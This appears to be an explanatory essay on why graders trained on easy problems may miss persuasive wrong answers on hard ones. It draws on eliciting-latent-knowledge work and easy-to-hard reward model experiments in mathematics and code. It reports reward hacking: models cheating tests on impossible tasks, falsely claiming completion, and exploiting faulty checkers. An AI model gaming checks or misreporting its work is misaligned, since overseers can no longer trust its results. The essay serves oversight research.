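# Honest Hard Answers and Persuasive Hard Answers: Why a Grader Trained on Easy Problems May Handle One and Fail on the Other

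## How graders trained on easy problems come to judge hard ones

Developers train language models partly by scoring their answers. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For school arithmetic, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the final number with an answer key. Nobody has a key for a new proof or a research plan, so the grader there is often another model. One way to get such a grader is to train it on easier problems, whose answers people can check, and then use it to score hard ones. How well this works may depend on whether the policy has trained on the grader's scores, because that training may change the kind of mistakes the policy makes.

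Model graders already supply training rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek used rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, and a "generative reward model", a language model that reasons about an answer before scoring it. This grader is the same network as the policy, the model that writes the answers. DeepSeek trained it to answer and to judge at the same time, with few human annotations.

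The method is also cheap. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored a policy's answers against about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt, for roughly $12 over 50 training steps. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then fell. A different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also preferred the trained policy, but that check could not show whether the answers were better or merely suited Gemini.

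### How a reward model learns

A reward model is trained to give an answer a numerical score. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) described a method that several later teams followed. Cobbe's team trained a GPT-3 model on 7,500 grade-school word problems with known answers, just long enough for it to learn the basics. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem from this model and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a separate model, called a verifier, to predict these marks by taking a problem and a proposed solution and outputting the probability that the solution is correct.

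Marking solutions by their final number is easy but slightly inaccurate, since a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as right. The marks also don't determine which rule the verifier learns. Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier much smaller than the policy still worked remarkably well, and suspected it often relied on fairly coarse heuristics rather than a thorough check.

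A grader that learns from final answers is an outcome reward model. A process reward model learns from marks on each step. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as positive, negative or neutral. Their model estimates for each step the probability that it is correct, and the score of the whole solution is the product of those probabilities:

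score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

A five-step solution with four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2 therefore scores about 0.16. One doubtful step is enough to sink it.

Outcome rewards are hard to cheat when the check on the final answer is sound, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, but a single number for a long solution doesn't show which steps helped. Process rewards do, but they come from a learned model, which can be biased and which a policy can learn to exploit. The two kinds of feedback have become harder to distinguish since graders began to reason in text. According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model that only has to give a verdict on the final answer can inspect the intermediate steps first, and rewarding it only for correct verdicts can reinforce this behavior.

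### What the scores are for

The simpler use of a grader is best-of-n. The policy writes n solutions to the same problem, the grader scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used n = 100. The policy doesn't change from one problem to the next.

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. If the grader scores some kind of wrong answer too highly, best-of-n will return such an answer whenever one appears among the n samples, but reinforcement learning can train the policy to produce them routinely.

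Both procedures put optimization pressure on the answers, meaning they select for a high score from this particular grader. The pressure grows with n when sampling and usually with the length of training when training the policy. It can make the selected answers worse even if the policy isn't trained. Cobbe and colleagues found that, with one of their smaller verifiers, the share of problems solved rose as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall as they sampled more. They attributed the fall to a wider search eventually finding solutions that fool the verifier.

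### Hard to solve and hard to check

A problem can be hard to solve but easy to check, or easy to solve but hard to check. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli takes seconds to make, but testing it would take years. Preparation can also make a problem easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can check the final answer to a competition problem that very few people could solve.

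Training a grader becomes difficult when problems are hard to check. A problem is checkable if people can get reliable labels of correctness at reasonable cost, however hard it is to solve.

Experimenters need to know the correct answers to test whether a grader is right. Most experiments on graders therefore use hard problems with known answers, hidden from the grader, as a stand-in for problems that nobody can check. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) did this with MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Levels 1 to 3 served as easy problems, with answers and worked solutions. Levels 4 and 5 served as hard ones, and training used only their questions. The design is sensible, but people can still check a level 5 problem, and mistakes in its solution may be easier to spot than mistakes in a solution to a problem that nobody can check.

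Another complication is that people assign the difficulty levels. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them. This ranking correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. For example, the correlation between the number of reasoning steps in a solution and difficulty for models was 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another. A set of "easy" training problems may therefore contain many that are hard for the grader, and vice versa.

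### Why labels run out

Labels in expert domains are both more expensive and less accurate. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite error rates as high as 40% among PhD students and PhD holders on sufficiently specialised physics questions, even though the questions have objective answers.

More recent evidence about the answer keys themselves points the same way. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. They first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, but when they checked with the contributors, they found that the subtle errors were in the contributors' own solutions. After those were corrected, the model had 49 of the 50 right.

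Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six widely used benchmarks. On three of them, the reviewers examined 152 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and they attributed four of the failures to the model. The rest were due to faulty questions, faulty keys, or automatic graders that rejected correct answers. One such grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, an equal quantity. These counts are a poor measure of how often an ordinary key is wrong, because the reviewers looked only at questions a strong model had apparently failed every time. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written questions in condensed matter theory, is a better guide. The reviewers repaired 29 of its questions or their reference answers and removed one question.

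All of these problems have a definite final answer, which makes them easier to check than problems without one. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues expected that more complex domains would lack easy-to-check final answers. The number of problems needed is another difficulty. Their step labels covered 12,000 problems, and an expert who took a day to solve each one would need nearly fifty working years to solve that many.

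### The hope of easy-to-hard transfer

If labels exist only for easy problems, the natural approach is to train the grader on those and rely on it to generalize to hard ones. Easy-to-hard transfer is how well such a grader grades answers to hard problems. Sun and colleagues hoped that graders would generalize further than policies, because evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one. Their graders did improve the answers to hard competition problems.

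For models that answer rather than grade, the evidence is mixed. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy data with training on hard data, testing on hard questions each time, and measured how much of the benefit easy data gave:

(score after easy data − score with no training) / (score after hard data − score with no training)

If a model gets 50% of hard questions right untrained, 60% after training on hard data and 58% after training on easy data, then easy data achieves 80% of the gain from hard data. In the experiments that used this measure, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%. But Kordi and colleagues, who measured difficulty by how well models performed, found only limited transfer, which weakened as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew. Training sometimes left a model worse than it was untrained. They suspect that reliance on human ratings of difficulty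 explains part of the disagreement in the field. Neither result applies directly to graders.

Researchers also respond to the shortage of labels by trying to strengthen the overseer. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh gives the example of debate, in which a model has to argue against another copy of itself while a person judges. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether debate and similar schemes work for research tasks that are hard to supervise.

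The other is to train a strong model on unreliable labels for the hard problems and hope that it does more than copy their errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability. This typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks, but results were particularly poor for reward modeling. Easy-to-hard transfer instead uses reliable labels, but has none for the hard problems.

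### Honest and persuasive answers

An honest answer is one written without pressure to win this grader's approval, and it can still be wrong. In one problem from the labelling work of Lightman and colleagues, a fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the task is to find the numerator. Writing x for the numerator gives 5x = 2(3x − 7), so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. Someone who forgets to double the 7 writes 5x = 6x − 7 and gets x = 7. That answer is honest but wrong, and the mistake is visible in the working.

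A persuasive answer is one that selection or training has shaped to get the grader's acceptance, whether or not it is correct. A policy shaped this way might reach the same 7, leave out the line with the slip, and add a sentence saying it substituted the result back into the equation. It need not intend anything by this, because training makes answers of that form more common if they score higher.

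Lightman and colleagues looked for wrong answers of this sort, which they called "convincing wrong-answer solutions" and defined as solutions that their best grader at the time rated highly even though the final answer was incorrect. They prioritized these for human labelling because each one exposed a mistake by the grader. The policy stayed fixed throughout their study, so it never learned to produce convincing solutions, and the ones they found were the ordinary errors that the grader happened to rate highly.

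The key measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Suppose a policy answers 100 problems and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and the grader accepts 4 of the wrong answers. The grader's false acceptance rate is 4/40, or 10%. Now suppose a second policy also gets 40 wrong, but its wrong answers look more like right ones, and the grader accepts 20 of them. The rate is now 50%, although the grader hasn't changed and the two policies are equally accurate.

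A false acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model wrote the wrong answers, even when no policy has been trained against the grader. *Variation in Verification* (2025) varied the difficulty of the problems and the ability of the model answering them. It found that problem difficulty mainly affected whether graders recognised correct answers, while the answering model's ability mainly affected whether they caught wrong ones.

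## The argument: easy labels fit two different graders

Training a policy on a grader's scores may raise the grader's false acceptance rate. One argument for expecting this compares two graders that could both come out of training on easy problems. The scores of a truth-tracking grader follow correctness, even where a wrong answer looks right. The scores of a plausibility-tracking grader follow surface signs that usually accompany correct answers, such as tidy algebra or a final number of a believable size. The argument has five steps:

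1. On easy problems, correct answers nearly always look right and wrong answers nearly always look wrong, so truth and plausibility nearly coincide.
2. Both graders therefore fit the labels about equally well, and training may produce either one.
3. Honest mistakes on hard problems still look like mistakes. Both graders catch most of them, so both do well in an ordinary test of easy-to-hard transfer.
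4. Training a policy for a high score removes the signs of a mistake from its wrong answers.
5. The truth-tracking grader still rejects these answers, and the plausibility-tracking grader accepts them.

The first two steps depend on how rarely the two rules disagree. Suppose people label 10,000 answers to easy problems, and truth and plausibility disagree on 50 of them. A grader that judges only by plausibility then matches 99.5% of the labels, even if every label is right. A grader that tracks truth matches only half a percentage point more, which may be less than either grader's ordinary error.

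Step 3 is a claim about the kind of mistakes that models make, and it holds less well for strong models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that a grader in *Variation in Verification* accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weaker model and 83% from a stronger one, although neither model had been trained on the grader's scores. Testing a grader on honest answers from a strong model may therefore show that it is poor before any training begins. The argument applies most directly to graders that pass this test.

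### A worked example

Suppose that of 1,000 answers to hard problems, 400 are correct and 600 are honest but wrong. A grader that tracks plausibility accepts whatever looks right, which is 95% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 380 correct answers and rejects 480 wrong ones, so it judges 860 of the 1,000 answers correctly.

Now a policy trains on this grader's scores. For simplicity, suppose it gets no better at solving the problems, but 95% of its wrong answers come to look right. The grader hasn't changed, but it now accepts 570 of the 600 wrong answers.

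| | Honest answers | Persuasive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the grader accepts | 380 of 400 (95%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | 120 of 600 (20%) | 570 of 600 (95%) |
| Verdicts that are right | 860 of 1,000 (86%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 380 of 500 (76%) | 380 of 950 (40%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.75 | 1 |

The likelihood ratio in the last row is the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the acceptance rate for wrong ones. It measures how much an acceptance should change anyone's mind. As Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows from Bayes' rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by this ratio:

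odds after acceptance = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before grading, the odds that an answer is correct are 400 to 600, or 0.67. With honest answers the ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which raises the odds to 3.17, so an accepted answer has a 76% chance of being correct. With persuasive answers the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the odds stay at 0.67 and an accepted answer has a 40% chance of being correct, the same as an ungraded answer.

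This could look like a successful training run to the developers, because the grader's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 95%. In practice, training would also change how many answers are correct. If that number rose to 600, 60% of accepted answers would be correct, but only because the policy had improved. When the likelihood ratio is 1, the grader's acceptance gives no information about whether an answer is correct, whatever the base rate. The number of correct answers can also fall while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimization.

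The policy also stops learning about correctness from the score. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. Gupta and Joshi explain that if a grader's errors are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. In the example, this difference falls from 0.75 to 0. The grader's errors here aren't random, so the formula is only a guide, but when the difference is zero, correct answers score no better on average than wrong ones.

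The shift begins with the 120 honest wrong answers that happened to look right. They received the same score as correct answers, so training reinforced whatever they had in common. Training also reinforced correct answers, and whether these or the convincing wrong answers become more common probably depends on whether the policy can find the solution. If it can, giving the correct answer may be the easiest way to look right, but if it can't, only wrong answers can earn a high score.

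Tasks with no solution are the extreme case. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites results on impossible coding tasks, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task in 29% of samples. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they show what models may do when they can't succeed honestly.

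For comparison, suppose a truth-tracking grader accepts 85% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, however persuasive they are. On honest answers, it gets 340 + 480 = 820 of its 1,000 verdicts right, or 82%. That is four points below the plausibility-tracking grader, so a developer who used this test to choose between them would choose the wrong one. After a model is trained against each grader, the truth-tracking grader would still score 82%, but the plausibility-tracking grader would score 41%.

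### Which wrong answers the policy can reach

No real grader tracks truth perfectly, and training can exploit a systematic error even in a grader that is right almost everywhere. Suppose a grader checks every line of algebra in a proof but never checks whether a cited theorem applies. Few honest mistakes are of this kind. If 30 of the 600 honest wrong answers have a misapplied theorem and no other flaw, the grader's false acceptance rate is 5%. A policy that learns to put its doubtful steps into citations could raise this rate to nearly 100%.

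Aksu handles this with the adversarial false acceptance rate, the highest acceptance rate that any source of wrong answers could achieve. If it equals the acceptance rate for correct answers, the worst-case likelihood ratio is 1, no matter how well the grader does on ordinary answers. Proof checkers can meet this demanding standard, but learned reward models often can't.

The worst case may be too pessimistic for a particular training run, because a policy can't be rewarded for a trick it never produces. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a grader's error depends less on how often the error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. They describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately added faults to a checker. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the policy's rate of correct answers fell to 0.6%,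 compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. With a similar fault for answers that opened with "Certainly", the rate stalled at 64.3%. A fault that worked only half the time didn't cause such a drop, because the policy didn't learn to exploit it. The size of the drop tracked the reward the trigger added multiplied by how often the policy used the trigger at the start.

The false acceptance rate that matters is therefore the rate over answers the policy can reach, including wrong answers it already writes occasionally and those that training could make common. Measuring this rate requires a policy that has trained on the grader's scores. The same gap exists in robotics. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robot policies, researchers usually measure a grader's agreement with the truth on behavior that nobody has optimized against it. The survey describes a partial check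 in which a panel of graders that the policy never trained on scores it again. A policy that has really improved should score well with both the original grader and the panel. This check is weaker if the graders make the same mistakes.

### Where the argument comes from

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an experiment on this kind of generalization in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). It uses a language model that has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. Such a model must have learned a good deal about what French sentences mean. Its developers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar and definitions, but not about tone. Christiano asked whether training the model on questions about grammar and definitions would also lead it to report what it has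 learned about tone.

He set the problem out as a grid, in which a tick marks behavior that training selects for:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

People can tell whether an answer about tone is plausible even when they can't check whether it is true. If they ask whether an author is angry or sad and the model replies that *en colère* means "angry", they can see that it hasn't answered the question. If it replies that the word *fin* suggests sadness, they can see that this is the right kind of answer, but not whether it is correct. Training for plausibility gets rid of models that give useless replies. Christiano wrote that the models that remain "either tell the truth, or have learned how to bullshit effectively".

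Christiano hoped that a model forced to be accurate about grammar and definitions would find it easiest to be accurate about tone too. He expected the experiment to fail without the training for plausibility, and he put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. He also worried that success with French might prove too little. Honest answers about French sentences are closer than convincing bluffs to text the model has already learned from, and they would lose that advantage on questions that no human can answer. He suggested repeating the experiment with a model that plays a game such as StarCraft and has never read anything about it.

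In this proposal, people deliberately reward plausibility to rule out nonsense. A policy trained on a grader's scores is under the same kind of pressure to sound plausible, and rewarding plausible answers reinforces bluffs as well as true answers.

Later that year, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the two possible outcomes more exactly in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and plans its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. The AI's prediction would have to account for the tampering, so in some sense the AI would know about it. To get at this knowledge, the developers add a component called a reporter, which answers questions about what is happening. They train it on simple situations where people can be sure of the answers.

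Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts what the AI has worked out about the world into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. In simple situations people believe the truth, so the two give identical answers. After a theft that no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

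A grader is in a similar position to the reporter, except that the question is "Is this solution correct?" instead of "Is the diamond still there?". Christiano and colleagues assume that the AI knows the answer, but a grader may be unable to tell whether a hard solution is correct. It can then fail without having learned the wrong rule. It may check what it can and judge the rest by how plausible it looks. Its grades would depend on correctness for easy problems and on plausibility for hard ones, and no label on an easy problem would reveal this.

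In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of the claim that correct labels don't determine which rule a model learns. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A model trained on these labels may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, and the training data contain no such code.

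Their theorem assumes that the training method has no bias among models that perform as well as possible on the training data, and that the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere outside those data. Under these assumptions, training may produce a model that simulates the evaluator instead of one that answers honestly. The theorem gives no probability for this, and real training methods are biased toward some rules over others, so the strength of the argument depends on those biases.

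*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, applies the argument to AI systems that do research on AI safety. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on another. They argue that if developers train research agents on human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They don't assume that the agents are trying to deceive anyone. The grader here is a person, but the mechanism is the same as in step 4.

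The same researchers consider training on easier tasks and hoping the skill transfers to harder ones. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a good new one. But if nobody can evaluate the new test, nobody can directly measure whether the training transferred. The researchers suggest two stand-ins: tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and completed research that the model hasn't seen. Testing the whole argument would still require training a policy against the grader.

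### Truth may be the simpler rule

The most common reason for optimism is that training may favor truth because truth is easier to learn. In another essay from 2021, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano explained the hope that a model could find a simple way to translate its beliefs into language. He reported that many machine learning optimists he had talked to expected some strategy to make capable models generalize honestly. Ansh makes a related point, credited to Roger Grosse, that the underlying structure of the data may be easier to learn than the labeler's biases. This seems reasonable for arithmetic, where "check that each line follows from the last" is a much shorter rule than a list of everything that makes a solution look right.

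Christiano's essay also gives two reasons why training might produce the other rule. If the labels contain predictable errors, a model that anticipates the errors matches the labels better than an honest one. And if a model already needs to predict what people will say, it can use the same computation to give the answers they expect, whereas honest reporting may require something new. The second reason could apply to graders built from language models, which have already been trained extensively to predict text and may already represent what a convincing solution looks like.

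Christiano and colleagues examined penalizing complexity during training. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while a direct translator needs only a link between each human concept and the AI's own representation of it. A penalty on complexity should therefore favor the direct translator. But the links become longer as the AI's model of the world grows larger and less like a human one, while the human simulator stays the same size, so the simulator may eventually be the simpler of the two. A penalty on computation time has a similar problem.

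A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator might give the same reassuring answer too often. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter can get around this by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers then vary more but are no more honest. When the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, a reporter that uses this trick is also simpler and faster than the direct translator.

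These counterexamples come from a method that rejects a training strategy if it fails in any conceivable case. They show that truth isn't always the simpler rule, but not that plausibility usually is. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would work.

The two rules also differ in how much computation a grader needs to apply them. "Check each line" is short to write down, but following it takes more work as solutions get longer and the steps get harder. Judging by appearance takes about the same amount of work for any solution. A grader that must give a score immediately may be unable to follow the truth-tracking rule on a hard problem, even if it learned that rule. Graders that reason before giving a verdict have more computation available to follow it.

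### Adding plausible errors to the easy data

If truth and plausibility nearly coincide on easy problems, developers can try to separate them by adding wrong answers that look right. With an answer key, they can label these answers correctly however well hidden the mistakes are. In the earlier example, a grader that tracked only plausibility matched 9,950 of 10,000 labels. If developers add 1,000 wrong answers that look right, it matches 9,950 of 11,000, or about 90%. A grader that tracks truth would match all 11,000, so it now clearly fits the labels better.

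Christiano and colleagues considered a version of this for the vault. A person operates the system, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels what really happened. This defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, because the operator knows tricks the observer didn't think of. But it doesn't defeat a reporter that simulates the best inference any human could make from the video, because that reporter detects every trick a human operator would devise. It can still miss a trick that relies on physics no human understands.

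A grader could likewise learn to recognize the kinds of disguised errors in its training data and still accept other kinds. That would be enough unless the policy can find those other kinds, in which case the grader could fail quickly. Adding plausible errors to the training data therefore weakens the first two steps of the argument but doesn't settle the last two. Experiments that train a grader on deliberately wrong solutions test this.

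The method can also backfire if the labels come from people instead of an answer key. Suppose that, of the 50 answers in the original 10,000 on which truth and plausibility disagree, 30 fool the labelers. The plausibility-tracking grader now matches 30 of those 50 labels, and the truth-tracking grader matches only 20. Friedl and colleagues proved more generally that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every model that does as well as possible reproduces the evaluator's judgement, mistakes included. People are most likely to make such mistakes on wrong answers designed to look right, so those answers need more reliable labels than ordinary ones do.

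### Exact checks

Another reply is to avoid learned graders wherever an exact check exists. In the programming language Lean, for example, a small program called the kernel can verify a mathematical proof, and a persuasive tone or tidy layout has no effect on the result. Aksu notes that the limit on a proof checker's false acceptance rate doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof. If no wrong proof can pass, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and a policy trained to get its proofs accepted can succeed only by producing valid ones.

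As Gupta and Joshi point out, the kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit they cite reported 4,833 findings across five formal benchmarks. Some statements were so badly formed that they were vacuously true, and others were impossible to prove. In another system, a model translated ordinary answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so roughly 15% of what it accepted was wrong. The translation reintroduces a fallible step that a policy might learn to exploit.

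Software tests leave larger gaps, because they run a program on only some of its possible inputs. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests. Gupta and Joshi also describe logic puzzles in which a model had to find a general rule, but the checker looked only at how that rule classified particular examples. Models trained with this checker learned to list the classifications one by one instead, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

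Exact checks are still a strong reply for mathematics. A formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so people can concentrate on checking the statement and let a program check the proof. No comparable program exists yet for a research plan or an assessment of an AI system's safety.

### Hard problems that people can check

Ansh questions whether the transfer has to be from easy problems to hard ones, because the subjects that people can check aren't necessarily easier. Ansh's example is that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be about as hard as AI safety research, but people may be better at evaluating cryptography simply because they have worked on it for longer. Developers could then train on hard problems in subjects that people can check and rely on transfer to other subjects.

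For a grader, this would mean training on reliably labeled mistakes as subtle as the ones it will face later. More of the wrong answers in its training data would look right, so plausible answers would be wrong more often than they are on easy problems. A grader that judged only by appearance would do noticeably worse.

The approach would also allow a better test. Ansh proposes evaluating oversight methods in such subjects with the models that developers plan to deploy, which avoids extrapolating from weaker ones. Developers could also train a policy against the grader in a checkable subject, then use the hidden correct answers to measure how far the false acceptance rate rises. This would reproduce the pressure in step 4 at the right level of difficulty.

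The results may not carry over to another subject. Ansh describes the approach as "far from guaranteed" and expects it to work better between two fields of computer science than between cryptography and population ethics. Both the signs of a mistake and the ways of hiding one may differ between subjects. A model deliberately working against its developers could also recognize the checkable subject and behave well only there. Ansh expects that transfer to harder problems will eventually be necessary too, but perhaps only after AI systems have helped make much more progress on safety.

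## Reward models trained on easy mathematics and used on hard mathematics

The main evidence that graders can transfer from easy problems to hard ones comes from Sun and colleagues, who tested this on competition mathematics in 2024. They trained graders only on easy problems, and the graders still helped pick out better answers to hard ones. They also trained policies on a grader's scores, as the argument requires, but the gains on hard problems were small, and they used labels on hard problems to decide when to stop training.

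### Graders built from easy solutions

MATH has 12,500 problems. Sun's team set aside MATH500, a standard subset of 500 problems, for the final test and another 500, chosen at random, for validation (checking progress during training). Both sets covered all five levels. The policies and graders for mathematics all started from Llemma, a mathematical language model, in versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (7B and 34B).

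The training solutions came from PRM800K, the step-labelled set of Lightman and colleagues, and from MetaMath. ChatGPT wrote the MetaMath solutions, and Math-Shepherd labelled their steps automatically, relying on final answers rather than on people reading each step.

The team trained outcome reward models, process reward models and combined models that used both kinds of label. They tested the 7B versions on solutions their 7B policy generated for MATH500 problems. Half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The outcome model classified 71.7% of the solutions correctly, the process model 63.5% and the combined model 74.4%. The process model was much more accurate than the outcome model on individual steps, at 80.4% against 64.3%.

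The outcome model's scores also agreed more with the process model's scores than with the final-answer labels used to train it. Sun and colleagues concluded that it had learned to judge whether the whole solution was correct, not only the final answer. This is weak evidence that graders learn something close to a truth-tracking rule, because two graders that both gave high scores to steps of a familiar form would also agree.

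### Choosing among many solutions

The team first used the graders for reranking, which means choosing among finished solutions by their scores. Their preferred method was weighted voting. It adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same final answer, and returns the answer with the highest total:

total for an answer = sum of the scores of the solutions that reach it

One of their examples is a level 5 problem about a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway. The correct answer is 10 meters. Among the sampled solutions, 139 gave 36 meters and 99 gave 10, so a majority vote would return the wrong answer. Weighted voting returned the right one because the scores for 10 added up to 23.7 and those for 36 to 11.3. The average score was about 0.24 for solutions that reached 10 and about 0.08 for those that reached 36.

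One solution got 36 by setting x/90 equal to 1/2.5, as if hours and seconds were the same unit. This is an honest mistake, and the grader gave the solution a score near zero. A persuasive version might leave out the units, state that the robot's rate is 0.4, and multiply by 90. The experiment doesn't show how the grader would score that version, because the policy hadn't been trained to write it.

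Sun and colleagues reported that reranking 1,024 solutions per problem brought the 34B model to 52.5% on MATH500. Weighted voting consistently beat a simple majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard levels. Even a 7B grader improved the answers of a 34B policy, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a strong model with a weaker one.

Transfer was best in algebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, and worst in counting and probability. This may be because an algebra mistake often makes a line of working invalid, whereas someone who counts the same arrangement twice can do every later calculation correctly. If so, even honest mistakes in counting problems are somewhat persuasive.

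Weighted voting also beat best-of-n, although earlier work had found little difference between the two. Sun and colleagues suggested that the grader was less effective because they used a weaker base model on harder problems, and that best-of-n may have over-optimized the grader's scores. In the robot example, a lone wrong solution that scored 0.99 could win under best-of-n, but under weighted voting it would add only 0.99 to its answer's total, compared with a total of 23.7 for the correct answer.

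This protection works only if convincing mistakes are rare or lead to different answers. A policy trained on the grader's scores could make the same convincing mistake in hundreds of solutions, and the scores for that wrong answer would add up. Reranking doesn't change the policy, so the 52.5% is evidence about honest answers and the few persuasive ones that turn up by chance among 1,024.

### The same method on programming problems

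Sun's team repeated the reranking test on APPS, a collection of programming problems in three difficulty bands. They trained the policy and an outcome reward model, both versions of Code Llama 34B, on introductory problems only, and tested on 100 introductory, 300 interview and 100 competition problems. The table gives the share of problems solved under the strict measure, which requires a program to pass every test.

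| How the program was chosen | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's likeliest program, no grader | 21.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| One random sample | 21.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Grader's choice from 4 samples | 24.0% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Grader's choice from 16 samples | 30.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% |

On interview problems, the grader's choice from 16 samples solved 32 of 300, compared with 18 for the model's most likely program, a clear gain one difficulty level above the training data. At competition level, the number solved rose from one to three, too few to support any conclusion. Counting partly working programs doesn't help much, since the average share of tests passed on competition problems was 10.5% with 4 samples and 10.0% with 16.

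### Training the policy on the grader's scores

The team trained 7B policies with reinforcement learning, using a process reward model trained on easy problems. Some runs used only easy questions, and others used questions from all five levels. The reward for easy questions could include a check against the answer key, but for hard questions it came only from the reward model.

The team compared several algorithms. PPO repeats the usual cycle of writing solutions, scoring them and adjusting the policy throughout training. Iterative DPO pairs better solutions with worse ones, trains the policy to favor the better ones, then samples new solutions and repeats the process. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of MATH500 problems, which is 238 at levels 1 to 3 and 262 at levels 4 and 5.

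| Solutions | Training | Questions | Grader used | Easy solved (of 238) | Hard solved (of 262) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 67 | 32 | 19.8% |
| PRM800K | DPO | Easy | Yes | 100 | 32 | 26.4% |
| PRM800K | PPO | Easy | No | 100 | 37 | 27.4% |
| PRM800K | PPO | All | Yes | 108 | 39 | 29.4% |
| MetaMath | Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 105 | 39 | 28.8% |
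| MetaMath | DPO | Easy | Yes | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |
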